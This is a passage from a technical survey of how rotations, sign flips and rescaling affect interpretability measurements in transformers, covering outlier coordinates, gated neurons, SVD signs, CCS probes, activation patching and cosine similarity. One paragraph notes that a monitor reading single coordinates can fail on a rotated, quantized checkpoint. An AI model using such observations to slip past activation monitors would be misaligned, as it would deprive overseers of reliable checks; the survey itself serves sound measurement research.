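| RMSProp | One shared gain | Modified | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One shared gain | Modified | 5.0 |
| Plain gradient descent | One shared gain | Modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | Standard | 323.0 |

RMSProp, like Adam, scales each weight's update separately, and gradient descent doesn't, so the first five rows support the suspicion about Adam. In the last two rows, either separate gains or the standard softmax brought the outliers back, so avoiding Adam's coordinates is not enough to prevent them. In longer runs with OrthoAdam and the standard softmax, most of the remaining outliers were at the first token, which many heads attend to when no other token is useful.

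Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found a similar combination of causes in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole and sets all the singular values of its update to about one. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. Adam still trained the embeddings in this Muon run, as is usual, but excess kurtosis was still 361 when Muon trained them too. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single normalization gain and an extra trained matrix next to the embedding and unembedding. With only one of these two additions, it was 67 or 703, depending on which they used.

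Theory helps explain why changing the optimizer is not enough. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) considers two matrices that act only through their product, and rotates the coordinates they share. This rotates the training path without otherwise changing it under gradient descent and Muon, but not under Adam or RMSProp. Optimizers like gradient descent and Muon therefore don't create special axes by themselves, but they also don't remove axes that come from other parts of training, such as separate gains or embeddings trained with Adam.

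Other training choices affect outliers. In *μnit Scaling* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had outliers in the inputs to their attention and MLP blocks under standard weight scaling, but not under the paper's alternative. The paper doesn't identify the mechanism.

This matters for current models because some developers no longer use Adam for most weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers used Muon for pretraining. Findings about the axes of models trained with Adam may not hold for these models. They may still have outliers along some axes, however, since Muon alone barely reduced the outliers in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

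*S2D* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing outliers, concludes from such evidence that their extreme size is mostly a by-product of optimization that the model doesn't need. The training experiments support this for models in general, because models without outliers perform about as well, but a model that already has outliers may still use them. It is also unsettled whether Adam benefits from the usual axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, but OrthoAdam nearly matched Adam in the experiments by Kaul and colleagues.

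### Signs of single coordinates

Nalagatla argues in *Bag of Dims* that concepts can be read from the axes of trained models without learning any new directions. The method takes about 50 example tokens for a category, such as animals, and finds the coordinates whose signs are most typical of them. It then scores any other token by how many of these signs it shares. Across 175 categories and four language models, a token from the category outscored one from outside it 97 to 99 percent of the time.

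The signs also affected the output. When Nalagatla flipped a category's signs in a late layer while the model was running, the logits of the category's words usually fell by 5 to 24. Flipping the same number of random coordinates had a much smaller effect.

This shows that the usual axes are good enough for reading categories, which is all Nalagatla ultimately claims, but not that they are better than other axes. A randomly oriented axis gives two vectors at an angle θ the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180°, so vectors 60 degrees apart share two thirds of their signs on average and perpendicular vectors share half. With thousands of coordinates, counting shared signs therefore measures the angle between vectors, and it should work in almost any rotated coordinates if the tokens of a category point in similar directions.

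The study's controls used untrained models, shuffled weights and random sets of tokens. They show that the patterns come from training, but a claim about the axes needs a test on randomly rotated activations, and the study reports none. One result even suggests directions spread over many coordinates, because flipping signs had an effect only when it involved at least 200 to 500 coordinates at once.

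### Special directions that rotate with the model

A direction can be special without lying along an axis. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda starts from the unembedding vector of the token the model predicts, such as "Paris". The method removes this direction from the activations, then sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them between prompts. Rotating the model rotates the unembedding vectors and the activations together, so this description is equivariant. Unlike outlier coordinates, which are the same for every input, the special direction changes with the prediction.

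Guda then scrambled different groups of directions at every step while models generated text. Scrambling the group that varied most changed the text after 1.2 tokens on average and produced a different kind of response in 42 percent of cases. Scrambling 12 random directions changed the text only after about 23 tokens and rarely changed the kind of response.

The experiment shows that some directions matter much more than others, but it is weaker evidence that the predicted token makes them special. The predicted token's vector was 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, so removing it first hardly changes those directions. Scrambling directions with a lot of variation also disturbs the model more than scrambling random ones. A comparison with the same number of ordinary principal components would help separate the effect of the predicted token from the effect of high variation.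 The predicted token's vector also depends on whether the final normalization gain has been folded into the unembedding.

### When a claim about coordinates is sound

A claim about single coordinates can be sound if it describes a particular checkpoint as its developers trained it. For example, coordinate 138 of a model might be 20 times larger than the others, and knowing this can help to predict rounding errors or explain how training went. But sparsity along the stream's axes can't support a claim about how the model works, such as "the model uses a sparse code", because a rotation can remove that sparsity.

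To show that the trained axes are special, a researcher has to compare them with other axes. Elhage and colleagues did this by measuring kurtosis before and after a random rotation. Kurtosis suits this test because it depends on the axes, and a measure that gave the same value in all coordinates could not detect special ones. The same comparison would work for lists of top dimensions, sign patterns and probes that use only a few coordinates. A result that is just as good after random rotations does not depend on the trained axes. If the claim goes beyond one checkpoint, the repeated training runs that Yao and colleagues call for should preferably use more than one optimizer.

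Parallel analysis can fail even when the residual stream has special axes. Suppose an outlier coordinate varies so much between tokens that the largest principal component lies almost exactly along it. Shuffling preserves that coordinate's variance, so without the scaling step the cutoff is about as high as the component's observed variance, and the number of components retained can fall to zero. Outlier coordinates can also distort cosines between activation vectors, since a few large entries dominate the dot product.

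### Rotated checkpoints in circulation

Rotating the residual stream can make a model easier to quantize. Developers often quantize models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits, but outliers make this difficult. Suppose a vector of width 4,096 has one coordinate of 640 and the others are around 1. Four bits allow 16 levels, so levels covering −640 to 640 are about 85 apart, and all the ordinary coordinates round to the same level. A suitable rotation spreads the outlier evenly, so that it contributes only 10 or −10 to each coordinate. The levels then cover only about −14 to 14 and are about 2 apart.

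Several quantization methods rotate the residual stream. As Karasan describes, QuaRot inserts fixed rotations and absorbs them into the neighbouring weights, while SpinQuant learns its rotations. *KurTail* (Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues) chooses the rotation by optimizing kurtosis directly, which is possible only because kurtosis depends on the axes.

QuaRot and SpinQuant greatly improve models stored in four bits, especially models with outliers. When Park and colleagues stored the weights and activations of their Adam-trained model in four bits by simple rounding, its perplexity was 14,476, too high for the model to be useful. QuaRot lowered the perplexity to 16.6 and SpinQuant to 14.9. Their model without outliers had a perplexity of 45.9 after simple rounding, which the two methods lowered to 14.4 and 13.7.

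Someone who studies a rotated checkpoint may find no outlier coordinates, even though the original has them and the two models behave almost identically. A list of important dimensions from the original would point to unrelated coordinates in the rotated copy. Anyone who has the rotation matrix can undo this by multiplying the activations by its transpose. Without the matrix, a monitor that reads single coordinates, with a threshold set on the original model, can fail on the rotated, quantized copy even if rounding has not degraded the model.

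## Measures whose sign is arbitrary

Flipping the sign of one coordinate changes a model's weights much less than rotating the whole residual stream, but it can reverse a conclusion. Claims such as "this direction stands for truth" or "this head hurts performance" depend on whether a number is positive or negative. In several common measurements, the model does not determine the sign, so the analyst needs a convention.

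### Residual coordinates in RMSNorm models

By Sweeney's theorem, an RMSNorm model with separately stored gains computes the same function under any signed permutation of the stream. Coordinate 17 in one copy can therefore be minus coordinate 203 in another. Flipping a coordinate means negating its entries in every matrix that writes to the stream or reads from it, while leaving its gain unchanged. If the normalized value is 3, the gain 2 and the next layer's weight 5, the coordinate contributes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 before the flip and (−3) × 2 × (−5) = 30 after it. LayerNorm models don't allow independent flips, so whether two coordinates have the same sign is meaningful in those models.

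These flips make it harder to match a model's coordinates with those of a relabelled copy, which is necessary for carrying a result from one to the other. The usual method runs both models on the same text, correlates every coordinate of one with every coordinate of the other, and picks the one-to-one matching with the largest total correlation. This works if the copy only reorders coordinates. But a flipped coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, the lowest value possible, so maximizing the total favours pairing it with the wrong coordinate.

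Suppose a model has four uncorrelated coordinates and the copy flips the signs of the last two. The correct matching has a total correlation of 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the partners of the last two raises the total to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the method selects that matching and gets two of the four wrong. More text does not help, because the correlations are already exact. Sweeney proves that when the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two are flipped, the accuracy approaches the share of coordinates that kept their sign, which is about half when the signs are random.

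Maximizing the total absolute correlation fixes this, and each sign can then be read from the matched pair. In the example, the correct matching now scores 4 and the wrong one 2. Sweeney tried both methods on relabelled copies of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Signed correlation recovered 49.4 to 49.9 percent of the coordinates, while absolute correlation recovered all of them, with their signs. Real coordinates are not perfectly uncorrelated, but the signed result is so close to one half that assuming they are evidently makes little difference here. For TinyLlama, 22 tokens of text were enough, though matching separately trained checkpoints is much harder.

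### Moving adapters and steering vectors

To measure the harm done by ignoring signs, Sweeney randomly reordered and sign-flipped the coordinates of two models, recorded the changes, and moved a LoRA adapter from each original model to its relabelled copy. The adapters had learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model and adapter | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, TinyLlama-1.1B |
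|---|---|---|
| Original model with its adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Copy without an adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Copy, adapter unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Copy, adapter reordered but signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Copy, adapter reordered with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen, an adapter with every coordinate in the right place but the signs ignored was no better than no adapter. The two scores, 0.945 and 0.944, differ by one review out of 872. The reason is that ignoring random signs reverses about half of the columns in an update that reads from the stream. Each reversed column is wrong by twice its own length, so its squared error is four times its squared length. The expected squared error is therefore twice the squared size of the whole update, while leaving the update out gives a squared error equal to that squared size. TinyLlama's adapter kept some of its benefit without signs,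 but the gain over no adapter was 11 reviews in a test of 200.

Steering vectors have the same problem. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the stream to push the model towards some behaviour. If v is the reordered vector and s_j is the sign of coordinate j, the cosine between the version with signs and the version without is

Σ s_j v_j² / Σ v_j²,

which averages zero for random signs. The version without signs has the right large coordinates but usually points in a nearly unrelated direction. Sweeney moved vectors for sentiment, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal between TinyLlama and relabelled copies. With signs included, the average steering effect changed by less than 0.00003. The ten largest coordinates of the original and moved vectors had almost no index in common, at most 0.05 out of ten on average.

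Sweeney introduced all of these flips deliberately. The tests confirm the algebra and show how much damage the flips can do, but they are not evidence that such flips are common. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their coordinates and signs.

### Why gradient times activation keeps its sign

A common attribution method multiplies each coordinate's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that coordinate. Flipping the coordinate's sign reverses the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same. For example, an activation of −2 with a gradient of 3 gives −6, and so does an activation of 2 with a gradient of −3. In both cases, the coordinate lowers the output on the given prompt by 6, to a first approximation. Whether its positive or negative values lower the output depends on the choice of sign, which is arbitrary because both choices give equivalent models.

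The order of the coordinates still matters. In Sweeney's tests on four language models, the ten coordinates with the highest attributions had no indices in common before and after relabelling. Undoing the reordering recovered all ten without using the signs. Likewise, in Adam's stored state, the running average of gradients changes sign with the coordinate, but the running average of squared gradients does not.

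### Gated neurons

A SwiGLU neuron has gate weights g, up weights u and down weights d. For a normalized input x, it adds f(g·x)(u·x)d to the residual stream, where f is a smooth nonlinear function. Flipping the signs of both u and d leaves this output unchanged, so the sign of a cosine is meaningful only if the cosine involves both u and d or neither.

| Quantity | After reversing u and d | Is the sign meaningful? |
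|---|---|---|
| cos(g, u) | Reverses | No |
| cos(g, d) | Reverses | No |
| cos(u, d) | Same | Yes |
| cos(g, u) × cos(g, d) | Same | Yes |
| Cosine between two neurons' gate weights | Same | Yes |
| Cosine between two neurons' up weights, or their down weights | Reverses if only one neuron is flipped | No |

Flipping the signs of stream coordinates does not affect any of these cosines, because the same coordinates flip in both vectors. ReLU and GELU neurons cannot be flipped, so all their cosines have a meaningful sign.

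*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) bases its classification of neurons on this symmetry. It uses the signed cosine between up and down weights and the absolute cosine between gate and down weights, with a cutoff of 0.5 for both.

| cos(u, d) | Absolute cos(g, d) above 0.5 | Absolute cos(g, d) below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
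| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |

When its gate is open, an enrichment neuron adds more of the direction its up weights detect, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional versions of both, the gate responds to a different direction. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, by an amount that depends on another direction. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that neither its gate nor its up weights detect.

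One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B has a gate–up cosine of −0.72, a gate–down cosine of 0.72 and an up–down cosine of −0.85. In an equivalent model, these cosines could be 0.72, −0.72 and −0.85, and the neuron would still be in the depletion class. Sign flips also don't change the main finding, which is that in all 12 models Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median up–down cosine is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers.

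Normalization gains can change the sign of the dot product between up and down weights. The classification's derivation leaves out normalization parameters. This doesn't matter for the OLMo models, which have none, but most of the 12 models have gains. For example, if the up weights are (2, −1) and the down weights are (1, 1), their dot product is 1. Folding in gains of 1 and 3 changes the up weights to (2, −3) and the dot product to −1.

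A neuron's class also does not determine its effect on every input. Because f is slightly negative for slightly negative inputs, a gate just below zero reverses the neuron's effect. The OLMo neuron above normally weakens the token "again", but Gerstner and Schütze found contexts in which "again" was weakly present and the neuron strengthened it.

### Does a gated neuron promote or suppress a token?

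Earlier work on GPT-2 separated prediction neurons, whose output weights point strongly towards a few tokens' unembedding vectors, from suppression neurons, whose output weights point away from them. For a gated neuron, this distinction has no meaning on its own, because the down weights and u can be reversed together without changing the neuron's output. Gerstner and Schütze therefore take the skew of the cosines between the down weights and all the tokens' unembedding vectors, and multiply it by cos(g, u). Both factors reverse together, so the product's sign is stable. They take cos(g, u) to indicate whether the neuron's activation is usually positive or negative, but warn that this is not very reliable.

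One of the paper's own examples supports the warning. The neuron it picked as the clearest suppression neuron by this rule has a gate–up cosine of only −0.03. On real text, the neuron's strongest activations are positive, reaching 14.4 compared with −2.3 on the negative side, and they promote the token "there". Most neurons have a gate–up cosine near zero, so this problem will not be rare. It is safer to run the model and look at the activation multiplied by the down weights, which is what the neuron writes and doesn't depend on the sign convention.

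### Singular vectors and principal components

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, with σ positive. Since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, the algorithm can return either (u, v) or (−u, −v). A principal component has the same ambiguity, because data vary equally along v and −v. The choice of sign does not affect the variances or the space that the components span, but it matters when someone names a direction or adds it to a model's activations. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) remarks that the choice makes no difference in most applications and so gets little attention. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Resolving the sign ambiguity in the singular value decomposition*, warned that the unstated choice can significantly affect what people conclude.

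Statistical software picks a vector's sign based on its entries. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) lists three rules: Stata makes the sum of the entries positive, MATLAB makes the largest entry in absolute value positive, and R's princomp makes the first entry nonnegative. For a component proportional to (2, −8, 7), Stata and R keep these signs and MATLAB flips them.

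Rules like these make results reproducible, but in an RMSNorm model they depend on coordinate signs, which are also arbitrary. MATLAB's rule turns the example into (−2, 8, −7). If we flip the sign of the model's second coordinate, this direction becomes (−2, −8, −7). Applying the rule again then gives (2, 8, 7), the opposite direction.

Rules based on inner products avoid this, because inner products stay the same when the model and its activations flip together. Bro's *Sign correction in SVD and PCA* describes a rule that points each singular vector the way most of the data vectors point, using the sign of their summed inner products with it. The sign is only weakly determined when the data lie about equally on both sides, as activations often do after centring. Labelled examples, if available, determine it more clearly. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering toolkit, reverses a principal component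 whenever the positive examples project lower on it, on average, than the negative ones.

### Naming singular vectors

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella argue in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) that, under a range of conditions, these vectors should line up with features the model represents. This gives researchers a reason to name each vector, but the name depends on whether they read the vector's positive or negative direction.

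Two papers from 2023 use vocabulary tokens to choose the sign. For value-output matrices, *Traveling Words* keeps the pair whose output vector is closest to some token's embedding. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* takes the 20 tokens at each end of a direction learned for steering and keeps the group that an automatic classifier rates as more toxic. Both rules are reasonable for display, but they favour the result the researcher is looking for. The more toxic of two random groups of words is on average more toxic than a single random group, so a chance baseline has to apply the same rule.

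In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure absolute projections onto a singular vector and interpret its plus and minus directions as two separate features. This is better than choosing one direction, provided that the plus direction on the query side stays paired with the plus direction on the key side, and minus with minus. An attention score contains terms of the form σ(x·u)(y·v), which are positive when the two projections have the same sign. Pairing plus with minus would describe queries and keys for which the term lowers the attention score.

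Gentile and colleagues describe each CLIP singular vector as a sum of concepts with nonnegative weights, so v and −v get different descriptions. When they compare heads before and after fine-tuning, they take absolute cosines because both signs are valid. To remove unsafe concepts, they use an automated judge to rate each vector's description, then set the singular value to 0 if the description is strongly related to unsafe content and to −1 if it is moderately related. Setting it to 0 removes the vector's whole contribution, whichever sign the vector has. They set it to −1 to push the representation away from the unsafe content, but whether this works depends on the input.

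For an input x, the head writes σ(x·u)v. Suppose v points towards unsafe content and the edit changes σ from 3 to −1. If x·u is 2, the head's output changes from 6v to −2v, as intended. If x·u is −2, the output changes from −6v to 2v, so the edit moves it towards unsafe content. Retrieval of safe material for unsafe queries improved slightly, from 29.3 to 29.5 percent for text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 percent for image queries. These scores combine both kinds of edit, so they cannot show whether the reversals helped.

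### Probes trained without labels

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as the same question answered with "Yes" and with "No", and the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. As *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) writes it out, training minimizes the average of

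(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term of the loss pushes the probabilities to sum to one, and the second discourages answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and so do 0.1 and 0.9, so a probe that finds truth does as well as one that finds falsehood. If the probabilities don't sum exactly to one, reversing the probe can change the second term a little, but this change doesn't depend on which statements are true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the method as a search for eigenvectors, whose sign is always arbitrary.

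Researchers usually settle the sign with labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes the original approach, which reverses the probe if its accuracy is below 50 percent. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) does the same with AUROC, the chance that a true example scores higher than a false one, on a labelled validation set. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but if the researcher picks the sign on the test data, accuracy can't fall below 50 percent, and random guesses on 100 examples would average 54 percent. Picking the sign on separate data avoids this inflation.

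One can also choose the sign without labels. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that the original work proposed a method based on conjunctions, which relies on the fact that "A and B" can never be true more often than A alone.

### The direction of an ablation or patching effect

The sign of an intervention's effect depends on how the researcher sets up the experiment and subtracts the results. In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. The score is often a logit difference, the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus that of a wrong answer.

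Suppose the score is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Putting a head's corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the score to 3. Putting its clean activation into the corrupted run raises the score to 1.

| Experiment | Score before | Score after | Before minus after | After minus before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the head in the clean run | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Restoring the head in the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

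The head supports the correct answer in both experiments. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) subtracts the patched score from the baseline, so a positive number in the corrupting experiment means that the head helps. Someone who subtracts in the other order but still takes a positive number to mean that the head helps will get −1 and wrongly conclude that it is harmful. They would make the same mistake if they kept the paper's order of subtraction but switched from corrupting to restoring.

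Replacing the logit difference with the model's loss would reverse the signs of all four numbers again, because the loss rises when performance falls. Some papers count a drop in the logit difference as success. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for example, reports the fractional decrease, because its patches are meant to change the model's answer. A fall from 4 to 1 would score 75 percent.

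The simplest remedy is to choose signs so that a positive value means the same thing in both patching directions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches in both directions between prompts with high and low counts of evidence. It computes the gain as patched minus clean when the activations come from high-count prompts, and as clean minus patched when they come from low-count prompts. A positive gain then always means that the patch moved the output towards that of the prompts that supplied the activations.

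### Where corrupting and restoring really differ

Even with the signs aligned, the two experiments measure different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. If either of two heads can produce the full score of 4 alone, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one raises the score from 0 to 4. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one lowers the score from 4 to 0, but restoring one leaves it at 0. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified one-block model, the effects of patching a component in and of deleting it from the weights depend on two generally unrelated quantities, neither of which bounds the other.

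The aligned signs can differ too. Let the score be 4 when two heads are both clean, 3 when only the first is corrupted, 1 when both are corrupted and 0 when only the first is clean. Corrupting the first head in the clean run lowers the score by one point, and so does restoring it in the corrupted run. The clean first head therefore raises the score when the other head is clean and lowers it when the other is corrupted. This difference is a property of the model, so no convention can remove it. A table of effects should therefore give the direction of patching as well as the order of subtraction. Readers cannot assume the direction, since some tools have a default. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, corrupts by default.

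Normalizing the score can also flip its sign. A common formula subtracts the corrupted score from the patched score and divides by the clean score minus the corrupted score, so that 1 means clean behaviour and 0 means corrupted behaviour. The denominator is negative if the model does worse on the clean prompt. With a clean score of −1, a corrupted score of 1 and a patched score of −3, the result is (−4)/(−2) = 2, which looks like strong restoration even though the patch made the model more wrong. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) prevents this by taking the absolute value of the denominator, which changes the result to −2. But the unpatched clean run on such a prompt then scores −1 instead of 1, so averaging it with ordinary prompts mixes two scales. Reporting these prompts separately, with their raw logit differences, avoids both problems.

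## Angles, lengths and dimension counts under rescaling

Rotating the residual stream or flipping the signs of its coordinates leaves the angle between any two activation vectors unchanged, but stretching one axis can change it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten instead gives (1, 10) and (1, −10), whose cosine is about −0.98.

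Normalization rules out stretching the residual stream by different amounts along different axes, but other vectors in the model can be stretched this way without changing its output. For example, multiplying one entry of a normalization gain by ten and dividing the matching row of every matrix that reads the normalized vector by ten stretches the vector along one axis and shrinks the stored weights along the same axis. Inside an attention head, the queries can be stretched along an axis if the keys are shrunk by the same factor, and even with RoPE each rotary plane can have its own scale.

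Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting some of a head's stored keys. It chooses which keys to delete by the cosines between them, so it can delete the keys of different tokens in two models that compute the same function. The method may still work well in practice, but cosines between keys can't explain what the head computes, because attention scores depend only on the products of queries with keys.

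### Cosines that training leaves undetermined

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this freedom can make cosines arbitrary in a simple recommender system. The system learns a vector, or embedding, for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Suppose a user has the embedding (3, 2) and two items have (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives predictions of 5 and 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by ten and divide the user's by ten, the user becomes (0.3, 2) and the items become (10, 1) and (10, −1). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items rises from 0 to 0.98.

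Whether training determines the scale of each embedding dimension depends on regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. Let A be the matrix that turns a user's history into an embedding, and let the rows of B be the item embeddings. If the penalty applies only to the product ABᵀ, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes all the items perpendicular to each other, so each item is similar only to itself. Another choice gives users the same similarities as in the raw data, without the smoothing the model learned.

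If the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't change the cosines, so they are determined. It remains open whether these cosines measure similarity of meaning well. Steck and colleagues compare this case to weight decay, so their proof doesn't show that cosines are undetermined in models trained that way. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different regularization, but they prove their results only for linear models.

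They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and learned embeddings with 50 dimensions. Three scalings that the first penalty allows, and the single solution under the second, gave very different item similarities. Among other remedies, they suggest computing cosines between users' predicted interests instead of between user embeddings, since D cannot change the predictions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about representations in general, and recommends quantities that don't change under invertible linear maps.

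Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. Requiring every item embedding to have length 1 during training rules out most unequal stretching of the coordinates. Dividing the embeddings by their lengths after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed their directions. Contrastive models such as CLIP normalize their embeddings during training, so Bouhsine considers their cosines sound.

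However, Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because it needs enough items in sufficiently varied directions, which a large catalogue will normally have. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second coordinates by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this change, because its length would become 1.22.

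### Four candidate inner products

Every cosine depends on an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The usual one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. With vectors as rows, the general form is xMyᵀ, where the matrix M sets how much each direction counts.

| Inner product | Formula | What it assumes | What leaves its cosines unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | xyᵀ | Every coordinate counts equally at its present scale | Rotations, and one scale factor for all coordinates |
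| Standardized | Sum of xᵢyᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i | One standard deviation matters equally in every coordinate | Separate rescaling of each coordinate, and signed permutations |
| Whitened | xΣ⁻¹yᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations | One standard deviation matters equally in every direction | Any invertible linear map |
| Causal | xC⁻¹yᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors | Concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular | Any invertible linear map of the unembedding vectors |

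Suppose the activations in the two-dimensional example have uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The next table gives the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) as the coordinates change, with the covariance recomputed each time.

| Inner product | Original | First axis times ten | Then rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Standardized | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
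| Whitened | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standardization undoes the stretch only when the stretched direction lies along a coordinate axis. After the rotation, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5, so standardizing divides them by the same number and the cosine stays at 0.98.

Whitening has the widest invariance, but it discards all information about which directions vary most, so a direction that contains only noise counts as much as the one with the most variance. Whitening also needs many more activations than dimensions. With 1,000 linearly independent activations of width 4,096, Σ has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives every pair of centred activations the same cosine (about −0.001), so the cosines don't show which activations are alike.

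Weighting all coordinates equally can also make similarity scores less accurate. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested how well text-embedding models judge the similarity of expressions for physical measurements. Cosine similarity from the model e5_large_v2 had a rank correlation of 0.357 with the correct similarities. A regression with a learned weight for each coordinate's difference raised this to 0.481 on held-out data. Across all the models, the correlation rose only from 0.334 to 0.364. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures and found that the choice between cosine and rank-based measures depends on anisotropy, which is how unevenly the vectors spread over different directions.

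The cosine between a probe and a steering vector also depends on the choice of inner product, although applying the probe to the vector does not require one. When activations are rescaled, a steering vector v scales with them, while a probe's weights w scale inversely so that its readings stay the same. If both are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. After the first axis is stretched by a factor of ten, v is (10, 1) and w is (0.1, 1). The probe's reading of v is still 2, but the cosine has fallen to 0.20. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often treat the two as the same kind of object because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

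### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) consider a language model that turns the context into a vector λ and gives each token a probability proportional to exp(λγᵀ), where γ is the token's unembedding vector. For any invertible matrix G and fixed vector b, replacing every γ with γG + b and λ with λ(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that it does not single out any inner product.

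A real transformer has less freedom than this because its architecture restricts λ. With the final RMSNorm gain folded into the unembedding, λ always has the same length. Stretching some directions more than others would make its length vary, so in general only rotations are allowed. The Euclidean cosines between folded, centred unembedding vectors are therefore well defined in an RMSNorm model. This makes them reproducible but doesn't show that they reflect similarity of meaning, the property Park and colleagues wanted.

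Park and colleagues also require a causal inner product, which makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as a word's language and the gender it refers to can ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). To estimate a causal inner product, they assume that the values of two such concepts are statistically independent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to a family of inner products with one free parameter per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these parameters and set them all to 1, which gives the formula in the table.

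The causal inner product is therefore a form of whitening that uses the vocabulary as its data. It doesn't depend on G or b, but it does on the choice to count every token equally. Weighting tokens by frequency would give a different matrix C.

Park and colleagues tested it on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They estimated each concept's direction from pairs of tokens such as "king" and "queen". Most directions were nearly perpendicular, and related concepts, such as verb forms, formed visible groups. The Euclidean inner product showed some of the same structure but also odd results. For example, the direction from frequent to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and the English–French direction hardly overlapped with other language pairs. A random inner product showed no such structure.

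The theory also predicts that multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by C⁻¹ gives a steering vector for that concept. Adding the resulting male–female vector to λ raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the logit of "King" relative to "king". This experiment is stronger evidence than the near-perpendicular directions because it tests an effect on the model's output.

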